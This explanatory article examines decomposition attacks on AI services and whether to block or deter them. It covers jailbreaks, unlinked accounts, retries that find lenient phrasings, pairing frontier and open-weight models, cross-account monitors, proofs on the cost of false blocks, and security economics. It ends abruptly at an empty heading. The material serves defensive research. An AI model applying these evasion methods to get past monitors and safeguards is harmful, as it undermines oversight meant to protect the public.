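# Blocking Misuse or Making It Costly When Harmful Tasks Are Split into Harmless-Looking AI Requests

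## What split-up misuse is, and the choice between blocking it and making it costly

In a decomposition attack, a person misuses an AI service by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look permissible, sending them separately, and combining the answers where the service cannot observe it. These services run large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their operators train the models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check each request and answer. These defenses depend on the danger being visible in the text, which it isn't when the task is split well.

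Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of split-up misuse in *LLM Censorship*, calling it "mosaic prompts". Their example was a malicious program whose component functions are harmless on their own. They argued that no filter can guarantee safety without making the model far less useful. They also argued that companies should use access controls and user monitoring to handle misuse, as computer security does for other problems with no complete solution. Their proposal leaves open whether these controls should stop attackers outright or only make attempts slow, expensive and risky.

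### How splitting differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most requests in a domain, such as biology. In both cases, the forbidden answer appears in the conversation, where a good enough filter could in principle catch it.

A decomposition attack need not produce any forbidden answer. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which someone building a robot asks separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions are not rewordings of each other, and the one about batteries gives no hint of a robot, but the answers all serve a single project. If the law forbade robots, only the combination of answers would be an offence.

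Splitting up a harmful task changes what counts as a successful attack. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish a "security adversary", who tries to force a particular forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to learn something from outputs that may all be permissible. A jailbreak either works or fails, but an inferential adversary can succeed by degrees. The researchers measure that success by how much the probability the attacker assigns to the correct answer rises after questioning the model. A safety test that only looks for forbidden text would miss this progress.

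The attacker usually has access to a second model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that many malicious tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. A leading commercial model can do the hard part, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do the rest. The weaker model is typically open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's controls. Jones and colleagues stress that the commercial model can therefore contribute to harm even if it behaves exactly as its developer intended and never gives a malicious answer.

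Split-up misuse covers only some harmful tasks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a task only if the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own model cannot complete it unaided, and it can be divided into requests that each deserve an answer when read alone.

The condition about the attacker's own model is a condition about uplift: how much more an attacker achieves with the AI service than with the best alternative. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it as a subtraction,

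Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of a set of harmful tasks T that the attacker completes by exploiting the strong model, and r_weak is the share that a weak, compliant model completes when simply asked. If the weak model already manages 80 per cent, the strong one can add at most 20 points. The weak model stands in here for the attacker's outside option, which in life could also be another company's model, a search engine or a human expert. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. The same researchers found that web searches and unguarded open-weight models were enough to solve most existing safety-test tasks, so success on those tests reveals little about uplift.

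### What the defender can see

A stateless safeguard evaluates each request or conversation on its own. A stateful monitor evaluates a request together with earlier requests it classifies as related. Its effectiveness depends on linkage, the service's ability to identify which sessions or accounts belong to the same actor.

| Where the requests go | What the defender can see | What it takes to connect them |
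|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The whole sequence | Reading the conversation as a whole |
| Several sessions of one account | All the requests, in separate conversations | Keeping the account's history and finding the relevant parts |
| Several accounts | All the requests, under different identities | Linkage between accounts |
| Several providers | Only the requests sent to its own service | Information from other companies |

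A stateless safeguard can work within one conversation if it reads the whole exchange, but a user can defeat it by opening a new chat. The 2025 defence by Brown and colleagues therefore keeps a record for each user, assuming that a stable account identifier links the sessions. Using that record is harder than keeping it because, as Liao and colleagues point out, the defender must first find which past questions belong with the current one, and ordinary text search looks for similar wording, which questions about batteries and motors do not share.

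Spreading requests across several accounts also removes the identifier that would link them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group similar activity from all users and pass suspicious groups to a language model for review. But similar activity is only indirect evidence of a single actor. Sun and colleagues describe how, from inside the service, one attacker collecting the answers sent to three accounts looks identical to three strangers each keeping their own. A monitor can therefore let an attack through by treating the accounts as separate, or mistake strangers for conspirators by linking them.

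If an attacker uses several providers, no single company has all the requests, and nobody monitors a model running on the attacker's own computer. Attackers can also choose which providers to use. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that protection varies greatly between companies and between types of risk.

### Measuring a block

A false block is the refusal of a legitimate user's request. False blocks are hardest to avoid with matched benign requests, in which a legitimate user asks for the same capability that an attacker needs for one piece of a harmful task. In the world that forbids robots, people with electric bicycles would still ask about batteries, perhaps in the same words as the robot builder. Reading the question more carefully cannot distinguish them, because the difference is in how they will use the answer.

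An overall false-block rate can conceal this problem. If one legitimate request in a thousand is matched, a service could refuse every matched request and raise its overall rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, while shutting out everyone with an honest need for that capability. Sun and colleagues therefore set separate limits in their experiments of 1 per cent for matched requests and 0.5 per cent for unrelated traffic.

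Attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks for which the attacker obtains every piece needed. Withholding one necessary piece defeats the task, so a crude filter can score well by refusing a common capability to everyone. The success rate therefore means little without the false-block rate for matched requests.

### Prevention and cost

Prevention aims to stop the attacker from getting the complete set of answers. Official language tends to reflect this aim. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions "to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions".

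Making misuse costly means trying to make the attempt slower, more expensive or riskier than it is worth, while accepting that some attackers will still get the full set of answers. The relevant measure is evasion cost, the time, money and risk of exposure that a safeguard adds to the attacker's task. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating it by paying testers to defeat the safeguards and recording how many harmful requests they get answered for the hours they spend. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would spend that long. The aim is to test whether expected harm stays below a chosen threshold, even if some attackers succeed.

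Computer security has long called this comparison the work factor. A password of four letters has 456,976 possibilities, which is a serious obstacle to someone typing guesses by hand, but a machine that tries a million a second can get through them all in less than half a second. The effort an attack takes always depends on the attacker's tools, and AI is changing those tools. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold over three years, and argues that misuse now depends on whether the profit exceeds the cost.

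In practice the two aims overlap, because a block that an attacker can retry works as a cost. Suppose a filter stops each attempt independently with a probability of 80 per cent, and an attacker needs four pieces. With one try per piece, the attacker completes the set 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴), so the filter appears to prevent misuse. With up to twenty tries per piece, the figure is about 95 per cent, or (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁴. An attacker who persists until the end needs twenty attempts on average and meets sixteen refusals. If refusals carry no penalty, the filter only delays the attacker a little. If each refusal leads to the loss of an account that took a payment card and an identity document to open, replacing the accounts may cost more than the attacker can afford. Sun and colleagues prove a more general result about retries by attackers whose accounts the service cannot link.

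A high enough cost also prevents misuse by attackers who cannot pay it. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A defence could stop that person but only delay a well-funded group.

Attackers' alternatives limit what a service can achieve by blocking misuse or making it costly. Once evading the service's defenses is harder than using the next best route, a sensible attacker takes that route, and strengthening the defenses further protects nobody from that attacker. Open-weight models make this a practical concern. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help reaches the user. If an attacker downloads a model and removes its guardrails, only its capability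 limits the help it gives.

### What attackers pay, and who else pays

Attackers lose time to refusals, suspensions and failed attempts, and testers can record that loss more directly than any other burden on attackers. Safeguards also delay ordinary users, though not equally. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 adds a negligible wait for about 99 per cent of traffic and runs its slower checks mostly on the rest.

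Attackers spend money on accounts, computing and the search for a working jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* expresses the strength of a safeguard as the cost of that search. Fees and usage limits also affect legitimate customers, especially those who use the service heavily or have little to spend.

Skill is harder to keep scarce, because a skilled person can make a tool that others can use. Finding a universal jailbreak may take an expert, but Clymer and colleagues define it as something a person can apply trivially. Splitting a task doesn't always take much skill either, since Jones and colleagues had a weak model do it automatically. An honest user who is wrongly blocked, however, has to work out how to rephrase a harmless question, and may give up.

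Exposure covers bans, identity checks and reports to the police. Unlike the other burdens on attackers, it can come after they have the answers, as it did in an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered by joining evidence from separate sessions. It also depends heavily on linking an attacker's separate requests. Keeping records longer and requiring identity documents make this easier, but they reduce everyone's privacy, and people who cannot or will not supply the documents lose access.

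Worse answers are the least dependable way to make split-up misuse costly. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that splitting a harmless question gave worse results than asking it directly. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss of quality from jailbreaks shrinks as models become more capable. Defenders who make answers vaguer also make them worse for honest users. Glukhov and colleagues proved this trade-off in 2024 for defences that limit how much information leaks.

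### Evidence that would favour each aim

To support the case for prevention, a defence must keep attack success low even when the attacker opens new accounts and tries again after each refusal, while blocking few matched benign requests. A defence that works within one conversation may not work across several accounts. Sun and colleagues ask anyone claiming success to state the unit over which the monitor gathers evidence, why that unit matches how answers are actually shared, what happens after a block, and what a new identity or another attempt costs. Evidence that the service is much better than the attacker's alternatives would also support prevention, because a block would then withhold something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

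The case for making misuse costly depends on different measurements: how much money and effort a realistic attacker needs to evade the safeguards, whether the attacker still needs as much after a jailbreak is published or accounts get cheaper, and whether attackers give up when evasion gets harder or more expensive. The burden on legitimate users must also stay small by comparison.

The type of harm affects how much evidence is enough. A measure that deters 95 fraudsters in 100 may remove most fraud losses. If a single success could kill thousands of people, five undeterred attackers may be too many, so the case for prevention is stronger even where prevention is harder. Evidence that open-weight models offer nearly the same help would weaken the case for both deterrence and prevention, because attackers could avoid the service.

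## What theory proves about the limits of blocking

Two groups of researchers have worked out mathematically how much legitimate users lose when a service tries to stop decomposition attacks by refusing requests or withholding answers. Glukhov and colleagues measure the loss in information, and Sun and colleagues measure it in legitimate requests refused. Both find that some loss remains however carefully the service reads the requests. The size of the loss depends on assumptions about accounts, retries and what legitimate users want, and a service can change some of these conditions.

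### Why approving every answer is not enough

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a rule that passes permissible texts and replaces all others, for example with a refusal. They give several reasons why such a filter cannot guarantee safety. One is Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text how the program will behave, so no filter can sort all programs correctly into harmful and harmless. The researchers concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. Another reason is that a capable model can encode its answer. A filter that does not know the code cannot tell whether an innocent-looking text stands for a forbidden one, and it would have to block everything to rule out every possible code.

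Splitting a harmful text into pieces defeats the filter even if the attacker disguises nothing. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a permissible piece and S is the structure that joins them. The filter can confirm that each piece is permissible, but the attacker keeps S, so the filter never receives it. If the pieces come from separate conversations, the filter never receives them together either. Banning the pieces would not work, because harmful texts consist of ordinary ones and ultimately of single letters, which any useful model must produce.

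The researchers acknowledge that the example of letters also shows a limit of the argument. Someone who asks a model for the alphabet gains nothing, since they must already know the harmful text to arrange the letters into it. Splitting helps an attacker only when the pieces contain something the attacker lacked and the attacker knows how to join them. The argument therefore shows that blocking can't be guaranteed to work, but not how much an attacker would gain in practice.

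*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a more general starting point. It models an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules under which some capabilities together produce another, and calls a set safe if it cannot lead to anything forbidden. Combining two safe sets can create an unsafe one, and three capabilities are enough for this to happen. Suppose A and B together produce a forbidden C, but neither produces anything alone. Then {A} and {B} are each safe, but {A, B} is not.

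*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to derive a different limit. For some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. A more powerful filter might overcome this limit, but it still could not detect what a user later does with an answer.

### Harm as information gained

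To measure what an attacker gains, Glukhov and colleagues turned in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* to information theory. Their inferential adversary puts k questions to the model, in separate conversations if need be. If the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct answer to a harmful question rises from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief has grown, and the factor p₁ keeps the leakage small when the attacker is still almost as ignorant as before. An attacker whose probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent and one whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent have both multiplied it by nine. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 for the first attacker and 0.02 for the second.

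A defence satisfies their censorship condition for k questions and a limit ε if the expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every initial belief the designers have decided to guard against. Only shifts in belief towards a harmful answer count, so a defence that leaves the attacker confident in a wrong answer passes.

Checking every possible set of k questions is infeasible, so the researchers prove a limit on total leakage from a limit on each answer. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a correction for answers that depend on one another. The correction disappears when, for example, every answer follows directly from the same underlying fact. In that case, a service can keep total leakage over a hundred questions to at most 0.5 by limiting each answer to 0.005. The defender can rely on this upper limit, but an actual attacker may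 learn much less.

The small allowance per answer greatly reduces the benefit to legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues show this with a defence borrowed from survey research, where respondents add random noise to protect their privacy. The service returns the real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is the allowance, ε, divided by the most any single answer could leak. If one answer could leak 0.5 and the allowance is 0.005, t is 1 per cent. Legitimate users then get 1 per cent of the benefit they would otherwise have had from each question where the service applies the defence.

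An attacker who keeps asking needs a hundred tries on average to get the real answer, which is also the number of questions the guarantee covers. The defence therefore only delays the attacker, and it delays honest users just as long. The guarantee also fails if the attacker can open new accounts and go past a hundred questions unnoticed, so it depends on linkage as much as any monitor does.

A broader theorem applies to every defence that meets the condition. It limits what a legitimate user can learn from an answer to

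ε + H(user's answer | attacker's answer) + permitted information.

The middle term is the uncertainty that someone who already knew the answer to the attacker's question would still have about the user's question. The last term is what an attacker would learn from the reply about harmless conclusions. The limit is the smallest value of this sum over all the harmful questions and attackers on the designers' list, so one closely related harmful question is enough to make the limit strict.

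The loss of usefulness falls mainly on matched benign requests. In the imaginary country that forbids robots, a complete robot design would specify the battery. Anyone who had the design would have no uncertainty left about a cyclist's battery question, so the middle term is zero for that question. The cyclist can learn little beyond ε unless the answer also steers robot builders towards something harmless. Someone asking about the history of the robot ban loses almost nothing, because a robot design would not answer that question.

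Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to data privacy. Organisations considered records anonymous once the names were removed, until researchers identified people by combining harmless-looking details. The response was differential privacy, which adds noise and limits total leakage over many queries. A hospital can use it to publish useful statistics and still protect individuals, because noise that hides one patient barely changes an average over a million. But the cyclist and the robot builder want the same fact, so adding noise makes the answer less useful to both.

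The framework also requires a list of harmful questions and a description of what attackers already believe. Nobody can write these down completely for a commercial model, so the theorems prove that a trade-off exists but not how large it is for any real service.

### Why request logs cannot reveal pooled answers

Sun and colleagues measure harm by attack success rate, which is cruder but easier to count. They ignore mistakes in assembling the pieces, so that the model's errors don't make a defence look more effective.

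They then give the defender every advantage except knowledge of who shares answers with whom. This ideal defender has the full history of requests, exact labels for all the accounts the service can link, unlimited computing power and, optionally, perfect knowledge of which piece each request would supply. No real monitor working from the same records can do better, so any limit on the ideal defender also applies to real monitors.

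The central proof shows that one attacker with several accounts can be indistinguishable from several strangers. It compares two worlds in which three unlinked accounts ask about batteries, motors and sensors. A robot builder controls all three accounts in the first world, while three strangers hold one each in the second. The wording, timing and account details are the same in both worlds.

When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. (If its decisions are partly random, we compare the worlds using the same random numbers.) Its records are therefore still identical when the second and third requests arrive. If it allows all three, the robot gets built in one world and nothing happens in the other. If it refuses one, it stops a robot builder in one world and turns away an innocent stranger in the other, and it cannot determine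 which of these it has done.

Further analysis of the same records cannot distinguish the two worlds. A classifier's score, a summary of past requests, the model's draft answer and even its internal activations are all computed from the requests in the same way in both worlds, so they are the same too. Retraining the monitor on its own traffic fails for the same reason. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as proof of identity, payment records or knowledge of how people use the answers, can distinguish the worlds.

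The argument shows that two such worlds are possible, not that they are equally likely. If three new accounts ask three complementary questions within a minute, one person may well be behind them, and a monitor can act on that likelihood. In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups related requests across accounts, an approach that depends on attackers leaving such traces.

To guarantee that no harmful task is completed, a defender must refuse at least one request in every combination that would complete one, even when the requests come from different users. Deciding in real time requires more refusals, because the monitor cannot know which combinations will later be completed. On one set of 2,167 matched requests, Sun and colleagues found that a monitor with perfect knowledge of the pieces refused 22.4 per cent when deciding as requests arrived, while the minimum with hindsight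 was 17.1 per cent.

### The price when attackers get one try

To calculate exactly what must be given up for protection, Sun and colleagues add a stronger assumption. For each piece, the attacker's request is hidden among legitimate requests for the same thing, and given the records, each is equally likely to be the attacker's. The attacker gets one try per piece.

Suppose forty legitimate users ask about batteries, twelve about motors and five about sensors, and one robot builder asks about all three. The service can stop the builder by withholding any one piece, and withholding sensors blocks the fewest legitimate users. It cannot tell which of the six sensor requests is the builder's, so it has to refuse all six, including the five from legitimate users. If it instead refused all six on a randomly chosen half of occasions, it would stop the builder half the time and block 2.5 legitimate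 requests on average.

The general formula follows the same reasoning. For each harmful task, take the piece that the fewest legitimate users want and count their requests. Add up these counts over all tasks and call the total D. If the service accepts B false blocks on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

If the service refuses the attacker's request with some probability, it must refuse each indistinguishable legitimate request with the same probability. No policy can therefore do better than refusing requests for the scarcest piece of the task, which has the fewest such legitimate requests.

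The best policy makes one random choice for all tasks. With probability B/D, it refuses all requests for each task's scarcest piece, and otherwise it refuses nothing. Separate random choices would protect each task equally well but would help an attacker who needs only one success. With two tasks and a 50 per cent chance of protecting each, separate choices leave at least one task unprotected 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a joint choice.

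Sun and colleagues apply the formula to 91 harmful programming tasks that need 365 pieces in total, with one matched benign request for each piece. Refusing one piece is enough to block a task, so D is 91. Reducing attack success to zero therefore requires refusing 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9 per cent, which is about a quarter because the average task has about four pieces. If the service will refuse only 1 per cent of matched requests, B is 3.65 and attackers still succeed 96 per cent of the time.

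Blocking requires refusing a smaller share of requests when some pieces are scarcer than others. The researchers' larger collection has 11,393 matched requests, with between 10 and 53 for each piece. Blocking every task by refusing its scarcest piece would mean refusing 1,998 requests, or 17.5 per cent. Blocking only the quarter of tasks that require the fewest refusals would reduce this to 2.2 per cent, but those tasks are not necessarily the ones that would do the most harm.

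### When the service can recognise its legitimate users

These prices assume that legitimate users look as unfamiliar to the service as attackers do. Sun and colleagues also work out the opposite case, where all the legitimate requests for a piece come from one stable, recognisable group and the attacker uses a new account.

The service can then refuse the first request for a chosen piece from any group it has not met before, and allow the group's later requests. The attacker, who gets only one try, never obtains the piece, while each legitimate group is refused once. With one chosen piece per task, complete protection means refusing 91 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 0.8 per cent. If every legitimate user also arrives through a new account, the rule refuses all of them and the share of requests refused returns to 17.5 per cent.

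The requests and the harmful tasks are the same in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from what the service knows about the people asking. A company whose customers have long histories is therefore in a better position than one offering free access without registration, even if both run the same model and filter.

Most services would fall in between. The researchers generated 1,800 other ways of grouping the legitimate requests. They did not claim that any of these matched real traffic. For one set of 800 random groupings, with false blocks limited to 1 per cent of matched requests, the median attack success rate was 80.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from 36 to 91 per cent.

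### What retries change

Attackers and customers can both try again after a refusal, so Sun and colleagues let everyone make up to R tries for each piece. They write β for the share of matched requests that the service refuses, and d for the share it would have to refuse to protect every task completely if each piece allowed only one try.

Suppose the service protects the tasks with probability x. To do so it must refuse all R tries for the chosen pieces, including those from legitimate users. For every hundred legitimate needs, 100dx users will go away with nothing after R refusals each. Refusals therefore number R × dx per legitimate need, while the total number of requests rises to 1 + (R − 1)dx because of the retries. Dividing the first by the second gives β, and solving for x gives

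success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])).

The median grouping above has d = 0.0506. With β = 0.01 and one try, the fraction is 0.01/0.0506, or 0.198, so attackers succeed 80.2 per cent of the time. With sixteen tries, the term in square brackets is 16 − 0.15 = 15.85, so the fraction falls to 0.0125 and attackers succeed 98.8 per cent of the time.

| Tries allowed per piece | Attack success rate | Legitimate users who never get the piece |
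|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

*With 1 per cent of matched requests refused and d = 0.0506, calculated from the formula of Sun and colleagues.*

Retries also remove the advantage a service gains from recognising its customers. With the same 1 per cent limit, attack success rises from zero with one try to 37 per cent with two and 92 per cent with sixteen.

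Protection weakens as retries increase, but the last column of the table shows that fewer legitimate users are shut out. The service now has to refuse a person sixteen times to shut them out, so a fixed allowance of refusals excludes fewer people.

Sun and colleagues therefore offer a second way to count, by legitimate workflows. A workflow here is one user's need for one piece, with all the tries it takes. If f is the share of workflows that the service blocks completely, the formula becomes

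success = max(0, 1 − f/d).

Attack success no longer depends on R, the number of tries. A service that accepts the complete loss of 1 per cent of legitimate workflows holds attack success at 80.2 per cent whether people try once or sixteen times. When refusals are counted per request instead, the same policy with sixteen tries refuses 13.9 per cent of matched requests.

Counting by workflow seems closer to what legitimate users care about. Someone refused sixteen times has wasted more time than someone refused once, but both have lost the same help. On that view, retries alone do not ruin an ideal defence.

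Repeated attempts do defeat an inconsistent policy. The ideal policy recognises a piece of the harmful task regardless of the wording or account used, and keeps refusing it for as long as the attack lasts. Real monitors change their decisions with wording, timing and account history. Let r be the chance that a request for a given piece gets through when the attacker uses the version the monitor treats most leniently. With R independent tries, the attacker obtains that piece with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᴿ. The probability of obtaining the whole set is the product of these probabilities over all the pieces.

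As R grows, the product approaches 1 unless r is exactly zero for at least one necessary piece. A monitor can therefore block the task reliably only by refusing that piece every time, along with every legitimate request that looks the same.

The attacker can find the lenient version by trial and error, because they can see whether the service answers or refuses each request. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a standard learning method using only those outcomes raised median attack success from 47.2 to 99.4 per cent. The service gets no comparable feedback on its own decisions, because a refusal does not show whether the person who made the request was an attacker.

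### Which assumptions matter most

The trade-off between blocking misuse and serving legitimate users rests on the assumption that many legitimate users want the same pieces. If nobody else wants a necessary piece, the service can refuse it without turning away legitimate users. The trade-off also shrinks when several harmful tasks share a piece, because refusing that piece blocks them all. Sun and colleagues calculate that if 80 per cent of pieces were shared, complete protection would mean refusing 13.4 per cent of matched requests instead of 17.5 per cent.

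Their data show that a harmless reason for wanting each piece is conceivable, but not how many real customers have one. They kept only the 91 of 262 suitable tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched requests, and language models wrote those requests. The tasks also come from programming, where ordinary work and attacks use much the same components. The overlap could be much smaller in a narrow area of laboratory science, and blocking would then stop fewer harmless requests.

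Refusing a large share of matched requests may be justified if few legitimate users are affected. In one of the researchers' simulations, a monitor that refuses a quarter of matched requests refuses only about 0.016 per cent of all legitimate requests. That overall rate doesn't show how much the affected users lose, but if the harm were a mass-casualty weapon, a service could reasonably decide to turn those users away or send them to a human reviewer. The theorem gives the number of people affected, but doesn't settle whether the protection justifies the effect on them.

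Free, unlinkable identities matter for a different reason. They hide which accounts pool their answers, the one fact the ideal defender lacks. If the service knew this, it could allow every request except the one that would complete a harmful set, so no attack would succeed and there would be no false blocks. Perfect linkage is unrealistic, but the service can also make it expensive for attackers to stay unlinked.

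Suppose opening an account takes a fixed amount of money or effort. A regular customer spends it once and makes hundreds of requests, while an attacker who wants every request to look unrelated must spend it again for each one. This burdens the attacker more even if the service can't tell the two apart. Attackers can spend less by reusing accounts, but the service can then connect their requests. Among honest users, the burden is heaviest for newcomers who need only one answer, because they have no later requests to spread it over.

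Limiting each account to one try does nothing if new accounts are free. If accounts cost money, each refusal can cost the attacker money too, and even an inconsistent monitor becomes useful. If each request gets through with probability a and the attacker loses an account with each refusal, an attacker who needs n pieces loses n(1 − a)/a accounts on average. In the earlier example of four pieces, that is sixteen accounts if the filter stops 80 per cent of attempts, but only four if it stops half. An attacker with unlimited retries succeeds against either filter, but evading the stricter one costs four times as much.

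The same calculation shows that such a penalty could also hurt legitimate users. A legitimate user who needs one piece and looks just like the attacker also gets through 20 per cent of the time, and would lose four accounts on average before succeeding. The attacker loses more only because the attack needs four pieces. To widen that gap, a service needs a penalty that honest people can escape more easily than attackers can, such as a suspension that ends when the user proves who they are.

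## Economic models of when cost deters an attacker

An attacker with unlimited patience will eventually get past most safeguards, but few people are that patient. Security economists study how potential attackers decide whether an attempt is worth the trouble. Most of their work concerns theft and fraud, but Clymer and colleagues have built a similar model for AI misuse.

### Who pays when security fails

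Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, set out the case for an economic approach in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. One example was cash machine fraud. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank's mistake themselves, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks lost much less to fraud, even though they spent less on security.

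Anderson concluded that we should expect trouble when the people who could protect a system are not those who suffer if it fails. AI misuse fits this pattern because the AI company controls the safeguards, but the victims of a scam or a weapon mostly have no connection to it. Blocking harmless requests, however, annoys the company's own customers. A company that considers only its own losses may therefore choose weaker safeguards than the public would want.

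Testing has the same problem. Anderson criticised a certification scheme in which software vendors chose and paid their own evaluators, because vendors could shop around for the easiest examination. Clymer and colleagues try to counter this in their plan for testing AI safeguards. The testers earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the AI company, although the company still hires them.

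Anderson also used simple arithmetic to show why defenders struggle to find every flaw first. Suppose an operating system has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson printed 100,000, which does not follow from his figures). The defender therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug, despite doing 10,000 times as much testing. The defender does better if one repair removes many bugs.

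### The price of breaking in

Defenders who can't find every flaw can still measure how hard it is to find one. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed a measure called the cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. A company can estimate this cost by offering rewards. If someone sells the company a working attack for $5,000, the cost to break was at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the same attack. If the company keeps offering $5,000 and repairs every reported flaw until no more are reported, the cost has probably risen to at least $5,000.

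*AI Security Leaderboard* applies a similar measure to AI, using the amount of money an attacker needs to find a reusable jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest developers also watch black markets and buy any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice attacker might pay.

Schechter's rule of thumb was that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He added in a footnote that the rule fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an attack is worth to someone who can reuse it:

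value = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × penalty) / chance of exposure.

The chance of exposure is the probability that one use of the attack reveals the flaw and leads to its repair. Suppose each theft has an 80 per cent chance of yielding $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of a punishment the thief would pay $20,000 to avoid. Each theft is then worth $600 on average. If each use has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect to commit 20 thefts, worth $12,000 in total. Doubling the chance of exposure halves this to $6,000. If the flaw costs $8,000 to find, better detection alone has made the crime unprofitable, even though each theft is still as likely to succeed.

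Exposure matters less to a thief who automates the attack and robs everyone before a repair is ready. Schechter and Smith assume that this thief loses everything if caught, so each extra victim raises the risk of losing the whole haul. If every victim holds the same amount and adds one percentage point to the risk, the thief does best by stopping at about 50 victims. At two points, the best number is about 25. A misuser who finds a jailbreak and asks every question in one evening is in a similar position. A repair the next day comes too late, so only the risk of being caught that evening or later can deter them.

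### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) argues against the traditional assumption that an attacker will try everything and defenders must therefore block every possible attack. Under that assumption, almost every individual precaution is worthless, because leaving one gap is as bad as leaving them all. The assumption also cannot explain why most internet users escape harm while ignoring basic precautions. With two billion users and, say, two million attackers, there are 1,000 users for every attacker, so most users never face anyone who will try everything against them.

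Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, started instead from the fact that criminals who want money must expect a profit:

average gain − cost > 0.

The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. These requirements rule out many attacks that work in individual cases. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account, which occasionally works. Learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield.

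Profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The criminal must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it.

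Getting paid is often harder still. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so password thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

He also separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Sending spam to two million people costs little more than sending it to one million, but researching twice as many victims individually takes twice the work. A small cost per victim can therefore make a mass attack unprofitable, which is the idea behind charging senders for email.

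Herley's point about numbers does not carry over to AI services, because an AI company is a single target facing all its attackers and won't be overlooked the way one of two billion targets might be. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes a system's strength, measured by the cost of finding a flaw, from its risk, which also rises with the number of people who want to attack it.

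Herley's point about profit does apply here. If a scam earns an average of $2.00 per attempt and costs $1.50, a safeguard that adds $0.60 to the cost makes it unprofitable, even if every attacker who pays the extra amount gets through. The same safeguard wouldn't deter a scam that earns $50 per attempt. Herley limits his argument to crimes committed for money and accepts that blocking everything may be appropriate in "high-assurance settings", so he offers no reason to rely on cost to stop someone planning a mass killing.

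### The outside option

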